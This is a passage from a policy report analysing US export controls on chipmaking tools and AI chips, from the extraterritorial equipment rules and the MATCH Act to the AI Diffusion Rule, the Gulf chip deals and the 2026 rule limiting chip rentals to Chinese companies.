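Under either rule, a machine of a listed type becomes subject to the EAR if it meets either of two production tests like those used against Huawei in 2020, or if it contains a part from a plant where a major component is a direct product of specified American technology or software. Covington points out that this test for parts was new, and it matters most. A Korean company might design an etching machine and build it entirely from Korean parts, except for one controller chip from a Taiwanese foundry. If the foundry used an American machine to make the chip, the etching machine is subject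 to the EAR. BIS presumes that every chip has passed through at least one such American tool, because these tools are common in chip plants, and it counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of making a chip. A supplier that finds a chip in its machine must treat it as a warning sign that the machine may be subject to the EAR, and resolve the question before shipping. Since modern chipmaking machines all contain chips, the test reaches practically every machine on the list.

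BIS separately removed the de minimis allowance for listed machines that contain a chip of American origin, so a single cheap chip can bring a machine worth tens of millions of dollars under the EAR. This goes further than the American claims in the 1982 pipeline dispute, which were based on American ownership or licensed American technology.

### How the exemption rewards national controls

BIS exempted most allies from the license requirement by listing 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. A company located in one of them can send the most advanced machines to China without an American license, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed destination. The same exemption applies to a company in an unlisted country if that country has "equivalent" controls, which BIS defines as having the machine on its control list and applying the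 same license review policy as the United States.

South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among the 33 listed countries. BIS said the listed governments belong to international export control groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, and have the legal authority to control the machines. But South Korea also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the list seems to reflect American confidence that certain governments would cooperate, as well as the laws they had passed.

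The exemption is narrower under the customer-based rule. ASML needs no American license to ship a machine like the 1980i from the Netherlands to a footnote 5 customer, but it does need one to ship the same machine from Malaysia. Transferring such a machine within China also requires an American license. A toolmaker that moves stock to Southeast Asia to escape its own government's controls therefore comes back under the American ones.

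The equivalence test gives a government outside the list a reason to legislate. Its toolmakers must ask Washington for permission to sell advanced machines to China unless it adopts equivalent controls, in which case they ask their own government. Most of the sales are probably lost either way, because the government has to copy the American review policy along with the list of machines. But by legislating, it keeps formal control of its exports, and its companies deal with one licensing office.

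The Dutch decision of September 2024 is the best evidence that this incentive works. It came after an American rule with a similar exemption, and it relieved ASML of double licensing. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced that it would control more measuring and inspection equipment from April. The 2023 controls are weaker evidence, since Japan and the Netherlands adopted them before the United States claimed these powers over their machines. Ordinary diplomatic pressure and their own worries about China may have been enough to persuade them.

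BIS also tried to limit the damage to companies still subject to its controls. For footnote 5 customers, it generally reviews a license application case by case if a foreign machine that needs no American license can do the same job. Without this provision, American firms would have lost sales to exempt Dutch and Japanese competitors, and the Chinese plant would have been little affected.

The rule also created an exception that allows suppliers, including foreign ones, to send less advanced equipment to certain Chinese plants on the Entity List that do not make advanced chips. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report within 30 days of installing a machine, and confirm every February that the machine is not making advanced chips. Only one plant qualified at first, and BIS expected 306 advance notices a year for it. Toolmakers can confirm how their products are used more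 easily than chip sellers could, because their engineers often visit customers to maintain the machines.

### Samsung and SK hynix in China

South Korea's main concern has been its companies' access to foreign chipmaking equipment. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. The October 2022 rule threatened the supply of American tools to all three sites. BIS first gave the two companies one-year permissions. In October 2023 it gave their plants a standing authorization as "validated end users", under the program whose site-visit arrangements GAO had criticized in 2008.

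In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the authorization at the end of the year. It said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. Shortly before the change took effect, the United States approved annual licenses that allowed both companies to bring in tools during 2026. The plants kept working, but their owners now had to plan for the possibility that Washington would change or refuse the licenses each year.

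South Korea could not have solved this problem by copying American export controls. Equivalent controls would exempt Korean toolmakers from American licensing when they export from Korea, but would not entitle Samsung to receive American machines in Xi'an. The exemption mainly helps countries that sell equipment, and South Korea's largest chip companies buy it.

### Sales to China under the controls

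ASML's sales to China rose steeply in the first two years after the controls began.

| Year | China's share of ASML's total net sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about 14% |
| 2023 | about 26% |
| 2024 | about 36% |
| 2025 | 29.1% |
| 2026 | about 20% (company forecast) |

*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) gives the last two figures. IO+ puts the 2025 share at 33 percent, probably because it counts only machine sales and not service income. Other toolmakers depended on China at least as much. In their 2024 fiscal years, Chinese customers provided about 37 percent of revenue at Applied Materials, 42 percent at Lam Research and 44 percent at Tokyo Electron.

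Part of the increase came from Chinese companies buying machines while they still could. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. Chinese plants were also adding capacity for ordinary chips, which the controls mostly did not restrict. Demand elsewhere was weak in 2023.

The recent fall in China's share of ASML's revenue exaggerates the loss of business there. China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, or about €9.5 billion. Bakolia reports in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* that ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026. If China's share were 20 percent, sales there would be about €8.9 billion, only about 6 percent lower than in 2025, while sales to everyone else would have grown by more than half, largely because of AI.

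### What the MATCH Act asks of allies

The controls of 2023 and 2024 left a gap in the rules on servicing equipment. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service advanced tools in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so. Many in Washington also thought the allies had been slow to match American restrictions on sales.

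Congress is trying to close these gaps with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced a version in the Senate on 13 April. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include it, with few changes, in the annual defense bill. The defense bill's final text had not yet been released, and Congress had not voted on it.

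The fullest account of how the mechanism would work is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the text that Baumgartner offered in committee in April. It asks two things of each "allied supplier country", meaning a friendly country that makes critical chipmaking equipment:

- The country must require licenses for critical equipment going anywhere in China, with a presumption of denial, and for servicing that equipment.
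- It must apply the same presumption to nearly all equipment and parts for specified Chinese facilities, and require licenses for servicing there.

Other controls are acceptable if they have "the same practical effect". Equipment counts as critical if no company in China or another country of concern makes a comparable product in high volume. Some types count automatically, including less advanced immersion machines like the 1980i. Officials are also to consider components such as optics and deep ultraviolet light sources.

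The House bill gives the US government 240 days to certify that all the allied supplier countries have complied. The government can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, but only with evidence that an ally is already taking concrete steps toward matching controls. According to Zhang, the Senate bill allows a shorter period of 150 days, with a conditional extension of up to 90.

If an ally refuses, the Commerce Department must impose American controls on equipment from that country. It can claim jurisdiction over the machines, restrict the use of American components in them, or remove the exemptions that allies now have. Component restrictions could affect ASML because its subsidiary Cymer makes DUV light sources in San Diego. BIS must also write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain the controls and the penalties for breaking them. If the ally later adopts matching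 rules, the United States can lift its controls for that country, but it must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its rules.

The bill would therefore change the bargain of December 2024. Under the BIS rule, the Netherlands and Japan are exempt because they are on a list, even though they allow servicing that American companies may not provide. Under the House text, their controls would have to achieve the same results as the American ones and continue to do so. ChinaTalk calls the bill's controls "almost immutable" because a president could not withdraw them alone. But the House text expires after five years, so Congress would have to decide again.

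The House text exempts existing plants in China from its main restrictions if they belong to companies from outside the countries of concern. The Samsung and SK hynix plants would therefore avoid those restrictions, but they would still be subject to the licensing that BIS already requires. A plant would lose the exemption if a Chinese company bought it, and new plants would not qualify.

### Supporters and opponents

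The bill's supporters make a security argument and a commercial one. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that China could not make advanced chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, promised a "level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*).

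American toolmakers have complained since 2022 that controls that apply only to them send customers to foreign competitors. The House text addresses this complaint by forbidding the Commerce Department to extend the deadline in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The bill would give American toolmakers the same treatment as their allied competitors, but in a smaller market, because it would also tighten controls on American exports and would not bring back their Chinese customers.

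The Dutch government has objected more strongly since the spring. In May it said it wanted to remain responsible for its own export policy and preferred to judge licenses case by case, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). By November it was calling the bill's extraterritorial provisions "unacceptable". Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the aim was to stop the bill. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten as calling the bill "extremely unwise" and says that the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, also expressed serious concerns.

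These complaints resemble Europe's in 1982, but ASML depends more on American supplies than the compressor makers did. It needs American components for every new DUV machine, and a Dutch order to ignore American law would not give it another source for them. The Netherlands also accepts much of the American case about security and has restricted the same machines itself. It mainly disputes who should decide on the restrictions and how strict they should be.

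Japan has a similar stake, because the bill covers Nikon's immersion machines and other tools made by Tokyo Electron. Japan's 2023 controls show that it is willing to restrict equipment under its own law, but it has not adopted the American limits on servicing. Under the House text, Japan would have to adopt them or the United States would regulate its companies directly.

ASML argues that the bill would hurt the company and help its future Chinese competitors. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent, IO+ reports. The lost revenue would equal almost three-quarters of ASML's expected Chinese sales, so the estimate presumably assumes that customers would also stop buying machines that nobody could maintain. Dassen and Fouquet both say that tighter controls would speed up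 Chinese work on rival technology. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and China was already funding this work before the bill. But actually losing maintenance engineers would give a Chinese plant a much stronger reason to try domestic machines than the fear of losing them.

Negotiators in Congress softened the servicing provision before agreeing to include the bill. Eastland reports that foreign toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would no longer face an outright ban. How much this helps ASML depends on how BIS reviews the applications. The Senate bill had set a policy of denying them, and if that policy remained, the change would make little practical difference.

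The Trump administration had given technical comments on the bill by mid-November but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said that if the bill becomes law, he will ask the administration not to enforce it, and the Netherlands and the EU will consider whether countermeasures are necessary. The House text orders the Commerce Department to act against countries that do not comply, so an open refusal to enforce it would be hard to defend. But the text leaves the executive branch to judge whether an ally's controls have the same practical effect as American ones. A sympathetic administration could accept Dutch case-by-case licensing as equivalent if it was willing to defend the decision to Congress.

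## The worldwide license rule of 2025 and the bilateral deals that followed

The controls of 2022 and 2023 covered China and several dozen other countries, but a company in Poland or India could still buy as many American AI chips as it could afford. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send powerful AI chips to any country and capped the computing power that most countries could import. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it has since negotiated with important buyers one at a time.

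### Three groups of countries

BIS called a worldwide license requirement "the most effective way" to deal with the risks of exporting chips in large quantities, Mondaq reports. The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most capable unpublished AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

A buyer's treatment depended on its location and its headquarters:

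- *Eighteen allies*, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and ten members of the European Union, had no caps. A buyer located and headquartered in these countries needed no license, only a signed statement about how it would use and resell the chips.
- *Arms-embargoed countries and Macau* faced a presumption of denial, as did companies headquartered there, wherever they operated.
- *Every other country* could import 790 million TPP of chips under ordinary licenses between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and deny them afterwards. It could double the cap for a government that gave the United States suitable assurances.

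Companies with large data centers could also apply to become approved operators ("data center validated end users"), whose chips did not count toward the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

"Universal" approval was open to companies from the United States and the 18 allies. It let them build almost anywhere, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in those countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. "National" approval was open to companies from the middle group and covered one country at a time. Each company's allowance rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025, or about 40,000 H100s, to just over 5 billion in 2027, or about 320,000.

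The full text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) preserves in an unofficial copy, shows what an approved operator had to do in return:

- *Security.* Its data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server areas could have no windows. The operator had to vet staff for past work with the Chinese government or military.
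- *Chinese suppliers.* It had to end any dependence on AI chips and advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.
- *Reporting.* Twice a year it had to account to BIS for its advanced chips, facility by facility, including those it had moved, sold or lost. A nationally approved operator also had to hand over a list of its current customers.
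- *Inspection.* It had to keep records for five years and cooperate when BIS audited its records and buildings.

An applicant for national approval also had to explain how it could prove that its chips were still in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. These duties would have applied to foreign companies with no American owner, but only if they wanted the larger allowance.

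### What India could have imported

India was in the middle group, and its companies had four main ways to get chips or the use of them.

| Route | Limit | In H100s | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | 26.9 million TPP per buyer a year | About 1,700 | No license; the buyer certifies its use of the chips and its total for the year |
| Ordinary license | 790 million TPP for all of India, 2025–2027 | About 50,000, or 100,000 with a government agreement | A purchase order with each application; licenses generally valid for one year |
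| Approved Indian operator | 5.06 billion TPP per company by 2027 | About 320,000 | Security, reporting and supplier conditions |
| Approved American or allied operator | 7 percent of the operator's worldwide AI computing power | Depends on the operator | The same, except for the customer list |

Press reports usually gave only the figure for ordinary licenses. Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* (2025), for example, said that Poland could import no more than 50,000 advanced processors, although it later mentioned the larger allowance for approved companies. India had the same cap, but one approved operator there could have installed more than six times that many chips.

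*Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research center, compares these limits with India's plans at the time. The government's national AI program aimed to install 10,000 to 18,000 processors, well below even the ordinary cap.

But the limits were based on computing power, so newer chips would have used them up faster. Takshashila puts the TPP of Nvidia's B200 at about 2.2 times that of the H100, which would reduce the ordinary cap to about 23,000 chips. An American chip executive cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cap at roughly 17,000 next-generation chips and expected India to reach it soon because demand for running AI models was growing. He also thought the 7 percent limit could interfere with American cloud companies' plans to invest in India.

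India's harder problem was getting approval. National approval depended on an arrangement between the two governments, and Takshashila thought it implausible that BIS would approve an Indian company without one. Smaller data center companies would also have struggled to meet FedRAMP High or to separate themselves from Chinese suppliers. India would therefore have had to negotiate for the largest quantities, even though the rule published them in advance.

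### Objections and defenses

The rule treated European Union member states differently. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 member states that faced caps, among them Poland, Czechia, Greece and Portugal, while Norway and Britain, which are not members, had none. A German cloud company could have filled a data center in Germany with AI chips without a license, but it would have needed a license or operator approval to do the same in Poland. Members of the Parliament objected that this threatened the single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely between member states.

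In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the European Commission argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland was offended by its place in the middle group, and President Andrzej Duda complained that his country had ended up in the "second basket" (translation by Small Wars Journal, 2025).

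Nvidia and AMD, which stood to lose sales, said the caps could push countries to buy Chinese AI technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted a slower shift, in which middle-group countries would together develop hardware and software that was less advanced but good enough to reduce their dependence on Washington. Takshashila expected approved Indian operators to become so committed to American technology that a switch to Huawei would be costly, but it also advised India to explore open chip designs for the long term. Nobody could test these predictions, because the caps were never in force long enough to make a country choose.

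The rule's defenders thought looser controls would help Chinese companies obtain chips through third countries. After the administration dropped the rule, critics of China in Washington warned that Chinese companies could acquire chips in places like the United Arab Emirates or use them there through cloud services, according to Silicon UK's *US Revokes Biden-Era AI Export Rule*. Moolenaar, of the House committee on China, wanted safeguards before more agreements went ahead.

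### Eighteen months without enforcement

In May 2025, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Many news reports that month said the administration had rescinded the rule, but its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In November 2026, BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights, the exemptions for allies and small orders, and the program for approved data center operators, according to Holland & Knight.

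In the meantime BIS enforced the older license requirements, which covered China and other countries the United States considered risky, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. They did not cover Poland or India. Most of the middle group could therefore buy chips without a cap, a license or a new agreement with Washington. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported that the administration said it would negotiate access country by country. But the administration had much less to offer a country whose companies needed no license.

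Some of these countries did make general promises. In an August 2025 joint statement, the EU said it would buy $40 billion of AI chips and adopt American security standards to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern", according to Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers*. Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026) presents India's February 2026 interim trade deal with the United States as protection against a return of the caps.

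The Commerce Department also drafted a new general rule. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes conditions that depended on the size of the purchase. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have received quick approval. Buyers of more than that would have had to disclose how they used the chips and accept inspections by American officials. A company that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have had to invest in US AI infrastructure, and its government would probably have had to give security assurances. The department sent the draft to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

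### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The two Gulf governments had money and energy, and they wanted Washington to relax its license requirement. President Trump visited both countries the week his administration dropped the caps. Nvidia agreed to send 18,000 of its Blackwell chips to Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and AMD announced a $10 billion collaboration with the same company. If each Blackwell chip had 2.2 times the TPP of an H100, the first Nvidia order alone would have used about four-fifths of Saudi Arabia's ordinary cap.

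The US and UAE governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power capacity of five gigawatts. Silicon UK cited a New York Times report that the US administration was considering a deal to send hundreds of thousands of chips to the Emirati company G42, some for a partnership with OpenAI and others directly to G42 with limited oversight.

The announcement of these deals did not mean that chips had been delivered. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 processors. The department said both companies would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it described those requirements only in general terms. American law normally keeps the details of individual license applications confidential, so outsiders cannot easily compare these conditions with the published standards of the Diffusion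 Rule.

According to Tom's Hardware, the licenses for both countries required them to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar invested in AI infrastructure in the United States. This roughly doubles the money a buyer has to find, although the buyer also gets an American asset. The condition has no obvious connection with keeping chips away from China.

G42's best-documented commitment on Chinese suppliers was in its April 2024 agreement with Microsoft, which required G42 to end its existing relations with Huawei. That was narrower than the Diffusion Rule, which would have barred an approved operator from depending on AI chips from any Chinese company. For other buyers, BIS relied on a warning. In May 2025, Capacity Media reported, it announced plans for guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls.

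BIS put part of the UAE arrangement into regulations on 14 July 2026. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that chips going to the UAE still need a license unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities. The list contains

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies,
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and
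- G42 and its cloud business Core42, for 270 days.

After that period, which runs until about April 2027, G42 and Core42 must have become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but BIS will look favorably on license applications for its chips. Other companies in the UAE can apply to join. BIS will decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. It will consider American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record of compliance. These criteria give officials far more discretion than the detailed requirements of 2025 did.

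The Diffusion Rule was still on the books when BIS issued the July rule, which amended the license requirement only for the less powerful of the two classes of controlled chips. For the most powerful chips, BIS left the requirement in place but stated in the rule's introduction that it would not enforce it against approved entities. In November BIS added a license requirement for the UAE with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight, so the policy no longer depended on a promise not to enforce the law. Approval does not override the controls on end uses, so G42 remains subject to the new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

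The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depends on individual licenses. The terms of those licenses are harder for other companies and the Saudi government's rivals to find out.

### Building a bloc by offer

The administration also wants countries to choose American AI technology on its merits. In July 2025, President Trump created the American AI Exports Program through an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The order directs the secretary of state to coordinate technical, financial and diplomatic support for "priority AI export packages". Each package is meant to combine chips, data center equipment, models and applications so that a foreign buyer can get a working system from a group of American companies. The Commerce Department wanted a "menu" of packages to promote to allies, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new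 AI export regime*.

The department accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and its notice in the Federal Register (2026) set a target of deciding on each complete proposal within 60 days. On that timetable, it would have finished by late September. Selected packages receive official support but are still subject to export controls, so a package for Saudi Arabia would need licenses for its chips.

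Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to coordinate whole supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The UAE joined soon afterwards, and India signed on 20 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported in June that the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had joined. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI, according to *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute.

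A smaller group went further on 15 November, when ten participants (the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and Britain) signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) contains the text. The signatories agreed that protecting sensitive technologies was a shared task and resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed subjects including supply chain cooperation and security. They also reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", which leaves each government to decide its own policies. The declaration commits them to consult and cooperate but does not entitle any country to a quantity of chips.

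The Netherlands and the EU did not sign, although both belong to Pax Silica and ASML makes the machines that the grouping would find hardest to replace. Five of the ten signatories (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the middle group of the Diffusion Rule. Membership has given them a place in the discussions but not reliable access to AI chips. BIS issued its new rule on the day of the signing, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), or the day after, according to another law firm. The rule imposed a license requirement on Singapore, kept one on the UAE, and disrupted the business of Israeli chip designers.

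### Caps and bargains compared

The January 2025 rule published its caps in advance, so an Indian company could look up how much computing power it might install in 2027. BIS said it wanted to give industry this kind of predictability, but the rule set no limits for later years and allowed annual reviews, and a new administration abandoned it within four months. G42 can plan over a much shorter period. It has 270 days of assured access, followed by a decision that depends on its nationality or on the judgment of American officials. The American companies on the UAE list have no such expiry date, which gives customers in Abu Dhabi a reason to prefer them.

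Bargaining lets the United States ask more of a rich buyer. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS offered every government in the middle group the same terms, a doubled cap in return for assurances, and could not have asked the UAE for matching investment without changing the rule. But the UAE also has leverage because American AI companies want its capital and electricity, and it obtained a list of approved entities that no other country has. The United States can bargain this way only with countries whose companies need licenses. The November rule extended that requirement to companies from Singapore and four other countries, and BIS said it might add more countries.

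The Diffusion Rule's uniform reports were an advantage for monitoring, because BIS could have added up the chips in every approved data center twice a year and compared operators' figures. It would have known much less about small orders, for which it would have relied mainly on statements by buyers and sellers. Negotiated access may allow closer supervision of a few very large sites, especially where American companies run them, but Congress and allied governments cannot judge that without knowing the license conditions. A government that wanted to impose similar duties on foreign data centers could copy the 2025 reporting rules almost word for word, which would be much harder to do with the G42 and Humain arrangements.

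## The 2026 rule on renting chips abroad and its reporting duties

Between 2023 and 2026 a Chinese AI company could not lawfully buy an H100, but it could apparently rent one in a data center outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits such rentals. It is an interim final rule, so BIS is collecting public comments while it is in force. Suppliers must now identify a foreign data center's customers before shipping AI chips to it, and some must report to BIS every month. The rule also applies to chips that reached their owners lawfully years ago, even if they are never moved again.

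### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, and again in 2014, BIS advised that its regulations did not apply to supplying computing capacity over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. In a passage that WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS took the same view of hosted software, so a foreign customer could run a program on an American server without any export taking place, provided that the customer could not download the program and received no code or license key.

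The October 2023 rule did not clearly change this. It required a license for AI chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. This covered a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. But as the National Law Review points out, the rule did not expressly treat chips as "for" a Chinese company if a Malaysian company bought them and rented them to it, and data centers went up in Southeast Asia to serve customers in China.

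For about a year, it was unclear whether even the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a license for the most powerful chips. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule made the headquarters test for these chips part of a new worldwide license requirement, and in May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing that requirement. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, where most buyers had never needed a license, could therefore argue that the test had lapsed.

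BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, rejected that argument. BIS had never stopped enforcing the headquarters test, which dated from November 2023, so suppliers still needed licenses to sell to such subsidiaries anywhere outside the United States. The guidance did not mention renting, but it let genuine data center operators go on using and servicing their existing chips "until further notice". Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance closed an ambiguity created by the retreat from the Diffusion Rule.

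### The limit of 12 million TPP

BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November in a press release that described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes its own rules, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing this one. The stated aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing controls. Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The text calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" because an executive order requires it, but this does not change which chips are involved.

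The central provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. A supplier needs a license to send AI chips, servers containing them, or related software and technology to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it knows that

- the data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, and
- that access is "to or for" companies that meet the headquarters test.

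Aggregate TPP is the combined computing power of all the chips counted. The test covers companies from Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Suppliers cannot use license exceptions, but they could still get a license because BIS reviews applications case by case.

The limit applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and copy data as a single system. An operator therefore cannot escape the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several such sites. The links can be digital, so the sites may be far apart.

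The word "for" also extends the control beyond the data center's direct customers. Holland & Knight say it covers a customer from another country that trains AI models for a Chinese company, helps train them, or provides models to it. A Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a Chinese retailer would count. Read literally, the language on providing models could also cover a European developer that rents chips in Malaysia and sells a Chinese bank access to its finished model. BIS may not intend to go that far, but a cautious operator would have to ask.

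BIS exempted computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", the tools that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. A tool qualifies only if it has no other purpose, and tools that generate new content do not qualify. A Chinese shopping company can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to choose what its customers see, but it cannot also run a chatbot on them. This is hard to check from outside because the same chips can do either job.

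### A Malaysian operator and its 758th chip

Suppose that a Malaysian company runs a data center in Johor with 5,000 H100s, all bought before the rule, and rents 757 of them to a Chinese AI company. The National Law Review puts the TPP of an H100 at 15,832, which gives:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

The 758th chip takes the Chinese company over the limit. H100s usually come eight to a server, so in practice the operator can rent out at most 94 servers. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, even if the chip stays in its rack. The operator therefore needs a license before it makes the extra chip available, even if another company imported the chips.

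WilmerHale's account suggests that the limit applies to the combined access of all customers that meet the headquarters test. On that reading, two Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each would together exceed it. Katten describes the limit in terms of a single company. It is safer for an operator to add its Chinese customers together.

Exports to a smaller data center may still need a license even if it rents fewer than 758 chips to a Chinese company. In its introduction to the rule, BIS says that the 2023 headquarters test already covers exports to a data center whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is a company that meets the test, and it defines primary as more than half of total computing power. If the Johor site had only 1,000 H100s and rented 600 to the Chinese company, the company would have about 9.5 million TPP, well under the new limit, but 60 percent of the site's computing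 power. On BIS's interpretation, the supplier would have needed a license to send those chips to Johor.

The limit allows fewer chips of newer types, as the National Law Review's estimates show.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
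| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The limit is less than half the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small orders. WilmerHale calls it notably low and expects it to affect more companies. It still allows some serious work, because it applies to the amount of computing power available at one time and not to how long the customer uses it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A customer with 757 H100s could match that total in about five months. The largest training runs of 2026 need far more, so the limit would do more to slow a Chinese company at the frontier than to stop a patient one working a generation behind.

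### What suppliers must learn about customers

Suppliers were already unable to avoid the controls by staying ignorant, and a note to section 744.24 now specifies what they must find out.

An American manufacturer selling servers to a data center in Germany must obtain enough information about the data center's know-your-customer checks to show BIS that the manufacturer did not know of a restricted use, even if the data center has no Chinese customers. Those checks must cover whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons located or headquartered in China or the other listed countries. BIS included ownership so that companies could not avoid the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the manufacturer knows of a restricted use. The manufacturer must then resolve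 the doubt before shipping or apply for a license.

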